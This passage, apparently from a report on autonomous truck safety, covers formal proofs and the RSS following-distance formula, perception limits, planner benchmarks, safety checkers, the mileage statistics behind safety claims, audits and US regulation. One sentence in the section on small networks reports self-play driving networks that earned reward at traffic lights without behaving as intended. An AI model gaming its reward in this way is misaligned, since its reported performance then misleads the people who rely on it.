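A proof needs a formal specification, which is a statement precise enough to prove mathematically, such as "the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls to zero". The proof covers every situation that satisfies its assumptions, including untested ones. In *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren consider formal methods suitable and useful for a limited component in a well-defined setting. They also recommend that a safety case state where such evidence applies and which tool produced it.

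Testing every input works only for components with few possible inputs. Suppose the automation may switch on only if six conditions hold, and the software records each as met, unmet or unknown. That makes 729 combinations, and a computer can try them all in under a second. A planner that receives the speeds and distances of eight vehicles has 16 numbers as input. Even if each could take only 100 values, there would be 10³² combinations, which is too many to test.

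Traceability proves less but applies more widely. An engineer can trace the requirement "drift no more than 30 centimetres" to the steering code and to the tests with full and empty trailers, and so knows which tests to repeat when the code changes. With a learned planner, the engineer can link the requirement to training data and tests, but no specific line of code implements it.

| Part of a highway truck | Proof | Test of every input | Traceable requirements |
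|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for switching on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Following distance | Yes, under stated assumptions | No | Yes |
| Rule-based planner | For individual rules | No | Yes |
| Learned planner | Difficult | No | To data and tests only |
| Learned perception | No, because nobody can formally specify what a pedestrian looks like | No | To data and tests only |

Simple software therefore has a real advantage in the upper rows of the table, and following distance shows how far a proof can go.

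### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They aim for a car that never causes a crash, but they don't claim it can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic can't stop others from hitting it.

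RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with "do not hit someone from behind". For a truck following a car, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2c

Here *v* is the truck's speed, *u* is the speed of the car ahead and *t* is the truck's response time. During that time the truck may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or more, while the car may brake at up to *c*. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

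The table below gives an example with both vehicles travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The example uses a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, and braking rates of 4 metres per second squared for the truck and 8 for the car.

| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v·t | The truck's travel at its original speed before it brakes | 25.0 m |
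| ½·a·t² | Extra travel because the truck may be speeding up | + 0.5 m |
| (v + a·t)² ÷ 2b | The truck's gentle braking, now from 26 metres per second | + 84.5 m |
| u² ÷ 2c | The car's hard braking | − 39.1 m |
| d | Safe distance | 70.9 m |

If the truck speeds up for one second before braking, it travels only half a metre farther in that second, but its braking distance grows by 6 metres. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* contrasts the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers use, which requires no knowledge of speeds or brakes. At this speed the two-second rule gives a gap of 50 metres, which is 21 metres less than the truck needs.

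In the proof, the car ahead brakes harder than the truck, so after their speeds become equal, the car is the slower vehicle and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both. If the gap becomes unsafe, the truck has to brake after its response time until the gap is safe again or the truck has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show by induction that each safe moment leads to another without a collision in between, so the result holds for a trip of any length.

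The truck can also calculate a separate limit for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest. With ten vehicles nearby, it makes ten calculations instead of analysing every combination. This works only if the rules are worded carefully. If a vehicle also had to speed up whenever another approached from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

Even a short proof can contain a mistake. An engineer at another company found a small error in the original derivation and published it on LinkedIn, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected it. This is mildly reassuring, because an outsider could check the derivation line by line, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

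Researchers have also applied formal verification tools to RSS. The case study *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the model, tests it, and refines it by adding detail in steps that preserve what the proof established. It treats RSS as an envelope in which a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits, but a car at an unsafe distance must make the prescribed response. Engineers can therefore verify the envelope once and let the planner choose any action within it. The model measures positions along and across a lane but omits the shape of the road, so a developer still has to show that this simplification is acceptable on real curves.

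### What the proof takes for granted

The 71-metre gap is safe only if the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. The truck needs 79 metres if the car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, and 110 if the car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that treating every car as if it could stop instantly would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values. In their 2025 safety argument fragment, Gyllenhammar and colleagues warn that worst-case assumptions can make a vehicle perform poorly, while assuming that other drivers follow the rules can make it unsafe.

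In the earlier example, where a car cuts in 30 metres ahead at 25 metres per second, the truck has to brake at 4 metres per second squared after its response time until it has slowed to about 70 km/h, even if the car isn't braking. Traffic behind the truck has to cope with this braking every time somebody cuts in. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the model, acknowledges that such responses may be quite harsh. If the two vehicles collide anyway, the car is at fault under the rules for cutting in recklessly, so the crash doesn't invalidate the proof.

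The formula's safe distance also depends on how hard the truck can brake. If a wet road halves the truck's braking but the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises from 71 to 155 metres. On a dry 6 per cent downhill slope it rises to 82 metres, more than the 80 metres that seemed ample in the earlier example of a following-distance standard.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that road conditions vary so much that using a single worst-case distance would produce a vehicle few people would want to use. It proposes dividing the operating domain into small, strictly bounded regions and proving each one safe with its own values. This is probably the best technical argument for a surveyed route. Surveyors can measure every slope on one highway, and a truck that drives only on dry roads needs far fewer braking values than one that also drives on ice.

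But the software must correctly identify which region the truck is in, because the planner can follow its rule exactly and still leave too small a gap if its inputs are wrong. If the road is wet and the software uses the value for a dry road, the truck will follow at 71 metres when it needs 155. If perception reports that the car ahead is doing 25 metres per second when it is doing 20, the truck will follow at 71 metres when it needs 85.

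### Whether a narrow domain makes perception easier to verify

Critics of the simple planner can therefore argue that its proof covers the easier part of the problem. Suppose perception causes 80 of every 100 dangerous mistakes and planning causes the other 20. A perfect proof of the planner would rule out at most those 20. If the camera never detects a broken-down car, the truck's planner won't calculate a safe distance to it.

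Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond with redundancy, requiring that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any object. They aim for no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake once in about 30,000 hours, independently of the other, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They therefore hope to validate perception with on the order of 100,000 hours of recordings.

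The weak point is the assumption that the two subsystems fail independently, as it was for duplicate steering. If 1 per cent of mistakes were shared, the two would fail together about 300 times as often as they would if their failures were fully independent. Different sensors don't guarantee independence. If engineers train both subsystems to ignore anything lower than 20 centimetres, both will miss strips of tyre.

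Supporters of a narrow domain reply that it also reduces what perception has to recognise. This is clearly right for the surroundings. If engineers wanted test recordings for every combination of 5 weather conditions, 4 lighting conditions, 10 road types and 50 object types, they would need to cover 10,000 combinations. For one highway in dry daylight, they would need to cover only 50.

The reply is much weaker for the objects themselves. All 50 kinds remain, because a ladder or a deer can end up on any highway, and overturned trailers vary in appearance. Highway speeds also require the software to recognise objects from farther away, which is harder because a pedestrian at 120 metres fills only one-sixteenth as much of the image as one at 30 metres.

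A developer can make verification easier by requiring less of perception. The following-distance rule uses only the position and speed of whatever is in the lane, so the software doesn't have to identify it. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so engineers can check them against targets at known positions. This approach works well for the back of a lorry but poorly for flat debris, and it can't show whether a person on the shoulder is about to step into the lane.

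Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that a precise description of the domain could also support out-of-distribution detection, in which software on the truck flags inputs unlike the training data. As long as it flags nothing, the developer has more reason to rely on earlier test results. But the detector itself has to be highly reliable, which is hard to show, and engineers have to update it whenever they change the training data.

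A narrow domain makes learned perception easier to test, mainly by limiting the weather, lighting and roads the system must handle. Perception still can't be proven correct, because no one can list everything that might appear in a lane.

### How well simple planners drive

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that simple planners drove better than learned ones in simulation. This matters because easier verification would be worth little if simple planners drove much worse. The paper compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each planner controlled a car for 15 seconds in each of 1,118 scenes. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers safety, progress and comfort. A collision that the car causes usually reduces the score for that scene to zero.

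The rule-based planner PDM-Closed follows the centre line of a lane. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It then simulates each path, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, and chooses the best. If that path would still lead to a collision within 2 seconds, the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92 in traffic that reacted to it. The best learned planner scored 72, lower than the 77 scored by a car-following rule more than 20 years old.

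Some learned planners have since caught up with rule-based planners on these scenes. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, list a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which learned by driving among copies of itself in simulation and used no human driving data from the dataset. *TerraZero* (2026) claims a higher score for another planner trained entirely through such self-play. Planners that imitate recorded drivers still trail the rule-based ones. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, report a score of 86.5, the best they know of for a purely imitation-based planner.

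| Planner | How it plans | Score in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN, tested in 2023 | Learned | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 |
| DriveMLP | Learned from recorded human driving | 86.5 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned through self-play | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Rules and learning combined | 94.2 |

Learned planners seem to have a larger advantage in harder scenes, but much of their lead on the Test14-hard set came from the inability of the rule-based PDM-Closed to change lanes. PDM-Closed scores 75.2 there in reactive traffic, while *MISTY* (2026) reports 82.2 for a learned planner with an added selection step. *RAD-LAD* (2026) points out that the set was chosen from scenes in which PDM-Closed had failed, often for this reason. A new rule-based planner that can change lanes scored 80.5 without any learned parts. A truck that always stays in the right-hand lane might not need this ability, but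 every ability that engineers add gives them more rules to verify.

The simulated traffic may also have favored rule-based planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) cautions that the other cars follow nearly the same model as the basic car-following planner, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced those cars with learned traffic that behaves more like human drivers, and found that this better revealed the strengths of learned planners.

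Comparing scores from different papers also requires care. On interPlan, a related set of unusual scenes, *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports a score of 52.9 for a learned planner called Diffusion Planner, while *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 24.7 for the same planner. The teams probably ran the test differently.

None of these results is good evidence about trucks on highways. Cars in nuPlan drive in cities at up to about 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the planner receives a perfect map and the recorded positions of other road users, so the test leaves out most perception errors. The 1,118 scenes total less than five hours of driving. The results do show that rule-based planning was a strong choice for ordinary driving in 2023 but no longer has a clear lead.

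### Small networks and hidden faults

*DriveMLP* also shows that a simple network is not necessarily easy to verify, because an engineer cannot tell from its size and structure alone how well it drives. The network is small by current standards, with about 2.3 million adjustable numbers. When Canevaro and colleagues trained it only to copy recorded actions, it scored 32.4 in reactive traffic. When they let the same network drive in simulation and rewarded it for staying close to the human driver's path, it scored 86.5. In a basic highway simulator, 49 per cent of runs ended early with the first method and 7 per cent with the second.

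Self-play can hide faults in a different way. The networks in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions in constructed tests without colliding. They also ignored stop signs, relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, and earned reward at traffic lights without behaving as intended. An engineer can search a rule-based planner's code for a missing stop-sign rule, but has to test a network to find faults like these.

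### A safety checker around a learned planner

A developer can combine the two approaches by letting a learned planner drive while a safety checker vetoes dangerous manoeuvres. Aurora's constraints serve a similar purpose. Suppose a truck is doing 25 metres per second, 90 metres behind a van doing 20. A checker using the RSS formula would work like this:

1. The learned planner ranks several manoeuvres. Its favourite is to move into the left lane, 50 metres behind a car that is also doing 25 metres per second.
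2. The checker reads the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and calculates that the truck would need to be 71 metres behind that car.
3. It rejects the manoeuvre and tests the next one, which is to stay behind the van.
4. The safe distance to the van is 85 metres and the truck has 90, so the checker passes this manoeuvre to the steering and brakes.
5. If no manoeuvre passes, the truck carries out a fixed response, such as braking in its lane.

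The checker repeats this several times a second. The developer can now prove that a short program applies the distance rule correctly, whatever the network proposes, and can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

In *Mosaic*, Le Large and colleagues combined PDM-Closed with a partly learned planner and placed one checker after both. The checker rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within 2 seconds. The combination caused 40 collisions in the 1,118 scenes without the checker and 16 with it. The partly learned planner alone caused 15 with the same checker, so the safety gain came from checking and stronger emergency braking, not from having two planners. Using both planners did improve the overall driving score.

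The team inspected the 16 remaining collisions and judged that 10 were unavoidable because of flaws in the benchmark and 2 were the other driver's fault. The other 4 came from noisy perception data and the checker's assumption that road users keep a constant speed and direction. These errors affected every version of the system that used the same checker.

The checker would need changes before it could protect a highway truck. It looks 2 seconds ahead, and in that time a truck travelling at 25 metres per second covers 50 metres, but the truck needs 78 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. If the checker detected a stationary car only at 50 metres, the truck would hit it at 54 km/h even if it braked at once. The checker would have to look at least 4 seconds ahead to allow for a one-second response. Over that time, other drivers are more likely to do something that a constant-speed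 forecast doesn't predict.

### Where a checker fails

A checker that uses the planner's perception software will be affected by the same perception errors. If the developer gives the checker its own radar, the radar and the planner's perception software will sometimes disagree. For example, if the radar data makes a metal bridge joint look like a stationary car, the checker will brake unnecessarily.

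Such false alarms are hard to keep rare. Suppose 200 trucks each drive 10 hours a day and check their plans 10 times a second. That makes 72 million checks a day, so even one false alarm in a million would cause 72 unnecessary braking manoeuvres daily. The developer could require three alarms in a row, which would filter out isolated errors, but a truck in real danger would then travel 5 metres further before braking. The software in Uber's test car in Tempe delayed braking for one second, also to filter out false alarms.

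Sometimes the checker has no safe manoeuvre to choose. In *Mosaic*, both planners' paths failed the check in 197 of 166,806 time steps, and the car then braked in a straight line without checking whether that was safe. This is a sensible last resort in a city, but on a highway it may stop an automated truck in front of another truck that is following too closely.

RSS limits this problem because braking from a safe distance is always enough to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. The truck has no safe choice only when an assumption fails, for example when a driver cuts in or perception detects an obstacle late, which is also when the developer most needs the checker to work.

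A checker enforces only the rules that engineers put in it. The checker in *Mosaic* tests for collisions but not for leaving the road or driving on the wrong side. A separate scoring step discourages those. A checker based on following distance would let a truck drive between the cones into a closed lane if the lane were empty.

### Limits that change with the situation

Fixed rules have to allow for the worst case everywhere. In their safety argument fragment, Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe a more flexible method that combines the budget for each type of harm, the operating domain and "situation awareness". Situation awareness here means a running estimate of the vehicle's surroundings, the uncertainty in that estimate, and what the vehicle can currently do, such as how hard it can brake.

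The vehicle combines this estimate with data on how often dangerous events occur in its domain and how other road users react to predict the probability of each type of accident. It compares the result with the budget and adjusts its driving. Suppose the budget allows one collision with a deer per million kilometres. On most of the route, a deer steps out close to the truck once every 100,000 kilometres, and at 90 km/h the truck hits one in ten, which just meets the limit. In a forest, deer step out ten times as often, so the truck has to slow down until it hits only one in a hundred. A rule that required the truck to assume a deer could step out at any point would force it to drive very slowly for the whole trip.

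A checker can use the limits to accept or reject planned paths, or a planner can search for the best path within them. The checker needs less computing, but the search may give better driving. Engineers could also update the deer data without repeating the safety work on the cameras, as long as the connections between the parts stay the same.

This method makes a statistical claim instead of a certain one, which suits rare events better. But it depends even more on perception, because the vehicle has to estimate how uncertain its own perception is. The fragment is also only an argument and has not been implemented. Gyllenhammar and colleagues list several problems that remain open, including how to detect unusual inputs, extend the method to every type of accident, and make it fast enough to run in a vehicle.

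### Networks that go straight from camera to path

End-to-end networks make verification harder because a checker can't rely on them for positions and speeds, so it needs its own perception system. The safety case then has to cover that system too, so the vehicle as a whole is no simpler.

Engineers often verify a complicated machine by specifying what each part needs from the others and what it guarantees them. Gyllenhammar and colleagues point out that this is difficult with machine learning because a tiny change in the input may cause a large change in the output. For instance, a sticker on a sign might change the planned path. Out-of-distribution detection can help when an image looks unfamiliar, but not when an ordinary-looking car behaves unexpectedly.

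ISO 8800, an international specification, has offered guidance on machine learning in road vehicles since 2024, but Gyllenhammar and colleagues regard safety cases for complex learned systems as an open challenge. By adding a checker and a separate radar, a developer could prove that a truck driven by an end-to-end network brakes whenever it is too close to a vehicle that the radar has measured correctly. The developer would still have to rely on tests to show that the network will recognise a pedestrian beside a broken-down car.

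## How much evidence is enough, and who checks it

No set of tests covers every situation, so a developer has to decide when to stop testing and launch. The most direct evidence would be the number of deaths per mile in crashes involving its vehicles. But deaths are so rare that a fleet could drive for years without one and still be far more dangerous than human drivers. Developers therefore combine road miles with simulation, track tests and analysis, and somebody has to judge whether the combination is convincing.

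### How many miles without a death

If a fleet averages *F* deaths per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. When *F* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*).

The developer wants evidence that the true rate is no worse than F. It chooses a confidence level *C*, such as 95 per cent, and drives until a fleet with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of getting that far without a death:

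e^(−Fn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the distance:

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so:

n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

According to a passage quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a test fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

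Even 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, with only a 22 per cent chance of having none. After one death, the developer would need 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Proving that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more driving. In 5 billion miles, average drivers would be involved in about 55 deaths, and a fleet that was 20 per cent safer in about 44. Over a much shorter distance, chance could easily explain the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 5 billion miles as RAND's figure for a 20 per cent improvement, but says such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This problem matters little with 44 deaths. It doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which came from the binomial distribution, as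 *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

The formula also works in reverse. Dividing 2.996 by the number of miles driven without a death gives the highest plausible death rate per mile, at 95% confidence.

| Miles without a death | Example | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Roughly Aurora's driverless total in October 2026 | 600 |
| 30 million | 200 trucks driving 150,000 miles each | 10 |
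| 275 million | Kalra and Paddock's figure | 1.09 |
| 500 million | Target for matching human drivers on interstates | 0.6 |

If nobody died in Aurora's first 500,000 driverless miles, those miles alone can't rule out a death rate about 550 times the national average. So few miles provide almost no information about deaths. This doesn't mean Aurora's trucks are anywhere near that dangerous, but the company's confidence in their safety has to come from other evidence.

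Less serious events provide evidence sooner because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to support the claim that its injury rate is no higher. Hard braking is more common still, but it is a weaker guide to deaths because a truck can brake smoothly and still fail to detect pedestrians.

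The calculation also assumes that the truck stays the same. If a developer replaces its planner after 400,000 of its 500,000 miles, only the last 100,000 were driven with the current software, and the highest plausible rate rises from 600 to 3,000. But if an update only changed how the truck cleans its sensors, discarding every earlier mile would be too strict. The developer therefore needs to justify in the safety case which earlier miles still count.

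Aerospace engineers had already faced this problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that the RAND work cited neither of two aerospace predecessors from almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Those limits mostly make road miles less convincing as evidence, so they don't help a developer who has too few miles.

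### Starsky's one in a million

FreightWaves quotes Seltz-Axmacher asking how investors were to believe that Starsky's unmanned run had only a "one in a million chance" of a fatal accident. The truck drove 9.4 miles on the Florida Turnpike, so the rate would be:

0.000001 ÷ 9.4 ≈ 0.000000106 per mile, or about 11 per 100 million miles

That is roughly ten times the national average and 18 times the interstate rate of about 0.6. The comparison slightly favors Starsky, because his figure counts fatal accidents while the national figure counts deaths, and some accidents kill more than one person.

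This was a small risk for a single run, and reasonable for a demonstration. An average driver would have had about a one in 10 million chance of a fatal crash over the same distance, and people accept much larger differences in risk when they choose to ride a motorcycle. But Starsky's rate may be unacceptable for a business, because 200 trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year would have about three fatal accidents a year, compared with about one every three years at the average rate.

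The figure is a round number from an essay about investors, so it shouldn't be treated as a measured rate, and Starsky's trucks may have been safer than it implies. The 9.4-mile run can't show whether they were. If the chance of a fatal accident on that run had been one in a hundred, the truck would still have arrived safely 99 times out of 100. By the formula above, 9.4 miles without a death rule out only a rate worse than about one death every three miles.

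A demonstration can still show that the steering, data link and software work together on a real road, and it can expose gross faults. Repetition makes it more useful. After 300 runs without intervention, a developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that no more than one run in 100 needs intervention. To support a figure like one in a million, the developer has to publish the analysis behind it.

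### Whether a narrow domain lowers the burden

A narrow domain lets a developer compare its vehicles with human drivers on the same highway in the same conditions. This benchmark is fairer than a broader one, but it is also less certain because it is based on fewer deaths. Suppose people drive 500 million miles a year on the highway and three of them die. The rate is 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, but chance alone could produce three deaths if the underlying rate were anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8. Ten years of records with 30 deaths would narrow that range to about 0.4 to 0.9, but the road and its traffic may have changed in that time.

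The lower human rate also raises the number of miles required. Showing that automated vehicles match a rate of 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 500 million miles without a death, almost twice Kalra and Paddock's figure. A narrow domain limits how many vehicles can drive those miles. Ten trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need 500 years. The 200 trucks in the earlier example would need 17 years.

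A developer whose system drives on only one highway therefore can't prove a low death rate from road miles before launch, and neither can a developer of a general system unless it already has a very large fleet. Even Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are just short of the 275 million needed.

Each extension of the domain requires more evidence. Suppose a company has driven 10 million miles by day without an injury and then drives 100,000 at night, also without one. The combined miles suggest a rate of no more than about 30 injuries per 100 million miles, well below the human rate of 77. But the night miles alone are compatible with a rate as high as 3,000. Combining the two would hide how little the company knows about how safe its vehicles are at night.

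HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a proposal commissioned by Britain's transport department, takes a strict view of extending approval to new places. It distinguishes the operating domain, for which engineers design the system, from the "target operating domain", the actual streets where the vehicle will run. Under the proposal, a developer that had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. "Go-anywhere" approvals are impracticable for the foreseeable future, according to the proposal, because there are too many kinds of road to identify and test.

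HORIBA MIRA wrote the proposal in 2022, mainly for low-speed vehicles and before today's large driverless fleets existed. Its rule suits Starsky's surveyed highway well, but it would be expensive for Waymo or Tesla. It may also be stricter than necessary, because tests of braking or of a backup power supply carry over from one city to the next, and developers only need to collect new evidence where it depends on the streets.

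### Combining scenario tests, simulation and road miles

A narrow domain helps most when the developer tests by scenario, because it leaves fewer scenarios to test. The formula still applies, with test runs in place of miles. To show that a truck fails in no more than one cut-in out of 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 cut-ins without a failure. A simulator can run that many overnight, while a truck might take years to encounter them on the road.

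An invented safety case for a highway truck might set these limits:

| Scenario | Times met per 100 million miles | Failure limit | Failures that kill someone | Deaths per 100 million miles | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in and brakes hard | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 300,000 |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 4 | 0.1 | 150,000 |
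| Closed lane with workers | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 | 6,000 |
| Person on the roadway | 1,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2 | 0.2 | 7,500 |

The expected deaths add up to 0.5 per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate of 0.6 on interstates. A truck would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show this directly, but the largest test in the table requires 300,000 simulated cut-ins.

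The numbers in each row come from different sources. Road driving shows how often the truck meets a scenario. In 200,000 miles it would meet about 200 of these cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within about 14 per cent. It would meet only about two people on the roadway, so the developer would also need police or highway records to estimate how often that happens. Most of the failure rates come from simulation, and crash statistics show how often a failure is fatal.

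Component tests provide the simulator's inputs, such as how often the radar misses a car at 100 metres. Engineers then repeat some of the scenarios on a track to check that the simulator gives the same results, because running more simulations can't correct an error they all share. For example, if real drivers brake harder after cutting in than the simulated ones do, all 300,000 tests are too easy.

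HORIBA MIRA's proposal requires evidence that there are enough tests and that they are well spread across the events the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet. Thousands of cut-ins at the same speed would satisfy the first condition but not the second. The proposal also calls for testers to record failures that happen to cause no harm, such as when the software fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the shoulder. If one in 50 undetected pedestrians steps into the lane and is hit, recording every detection failure gives engineers 50 times as many failures to learn from as recording only collisions.

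The table's main weakness is that it covers only scenarios somebody has listed. The gap between 0.5 and 0.6 leaves 0.1 deaths for unlisted scenarios. Road miles can help check that allowance. If the truck has driven its last 100,000 miles without meeting a new kind of event, new kinds could still turn up as often as 3,000 times in 100 million miles. If one in 10,000 of those encounters killed somebody, they would add 0.3 deaths, three times the allowance.

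No formula combines all of this into a single answer. HORIBA MIRA proposes that the developer weigh the coverage of the tests, the share passed, the realism of each method and the danger remaining from each failure. Policy-makers would then decide whether the resulting confidence was high enough. Two careful reviewers could disagree, so it matters who reviews the safety case and what evidence they can see.

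### Audits that companies pay for

Seltz-Axmacher complained that Starsky's safety work was invisible to investors, who expected founders to lie to them. An outside audit could have helped if the investors had trusted the auditor.

Aurora's own executives make its launch decisions, but in the first quarter of 2026 the company also hired the engineering firm Edge Case to review its safety case. In a three-month review, Edge Case assessed the case against NHTSA's safety elements and industry standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262, and concluded that it was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

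The auditors reviewed the structure of the whole safety case but only a sample of its claims. They chose the sample themselves, so Aurora couldn't steer them to its strongest evidence. Sampling can still miss serious faults. If 10 of 500 claims were wrong and the auditors picked 50 at random, they would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all 10. Edge Case's announcement doesn't give the size of the sample or list any faults the auditors found, so outsiders can't make this calculation for the real audit.

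Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that the companies say he did not select the project or influence the findings. That may well be true, but an auditor has an obvious reason to be lenient with a client that pays it and whose chief executive sits on its board. The audit is decent evidence that Aurora's safety case is complete and organised, but weaker evidence that every important claim in it is right. It also may not cover the second-generation trucks that Aurora launched in July under a new safety case.

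Waymo's audits were narrower, covering how it manages its safety case and its remote assistance. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had reviewed policies, interviewed staff, spent several days observing remote operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed industry best practice. But a company can follow good procedures and still underestimate how many of its cars will need help at once. In December, the San Francisco power cut produced a backlog of requests that Waymo's remote staff could not clear quickly enough.

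Auditors also lack an established method. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) observes that engineers have worked hard on building safety cases, but systematic methods for evaluating them remain underdeveloped. It proposes comparing a developer's argument with safety cases that others have reviewed, then assessing the quality of the evidence. The comparison should reveal a hazard the developer missed if another developer has listed it, but not one that every developer has overlooked.

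### California's test miles

California sets its own testing requirements instead of leaving the check to the developer. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to launch a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also prepare a structured safety case for its hardware, software and operations.

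The rules allowed automated trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which California had previously banned. They also set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. A company with Starsky's design would therefore have to show both that its truck could drive and that its remote drivers were qualified.

The mileage requirements are far too small to measure a death rate, but the 500,000-mile requirement for trucks can expose a very dangerous vehicle. At the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a vehicle has about a 68 per cent chance of driving 500,000 miles without an injury. At ten times that rate, the chance is only about 2 per cent. But the more dangerous vehicle still has about a 68 per cent chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury, so the requirement for cars would usually fail to detect it. Miles driven with a safety driver provide even less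 evidence about crash risk, because the driver may prevent crashes.

The state's continuing checks may matter more. Companies must report their mileage, system failures, hard braking and any vehicles that get stuck. Outsiders can use the mileage to calculate crash rates. The DMV can also restrict a company after it has launched, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

### The federal bills and the truckers' objection

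No federal law in the United States requires a safety case for an automated vehicle, but the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would. The bill would also create a national repository of crash and mileage data, according to PolicySoup's summary, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the bill would let companies haul paid freight while testing and stop states from banning automated driving systems.

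Todd Spencer of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objects that nobody would have to verify the safety case. In Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption*, he argues that the bill would let 80,000-pound trucks operate on the "unverified assertions" of companies that profit from them. He says companies would not have to give the government their safety cases before launch, "or possibly even at all".

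If the safety case stays in the company's files, a regulator may not discover a gap in it until after a crash, so the truckers' objection is sound on this point, even though they have an interest in keeping human drivers. Supporters can reply that American car makers already certify their own vehicles. That works reasonably well for brakes, because a regulator can buy a car and measure its stopping distance, but no similar test can show whether a truck maker's list of hazards is complete.

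The repository would be a partial answer. If 200 trucks together drove 30 million miles a year at ten times the average death rate, they would have about three fatal accidents in the first year. Average drivers covering the same distance would have that many in less than 1 per cent of years, so the problem would be visible quickly, but only after those accidents had happened.

A House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 on 10 February to forward the SELF DRIVE bill, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The bill was not among the 16 that the full committee approved in May, which are listed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

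A separate highway funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks. A truck's maker would have to show through a safety case that the truck was at least as safe as a human-driven one. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* explains that the maker would still certify this itself. The case would have to cover the operating domain, a hazard analysis and abilities such as recognising school buses.

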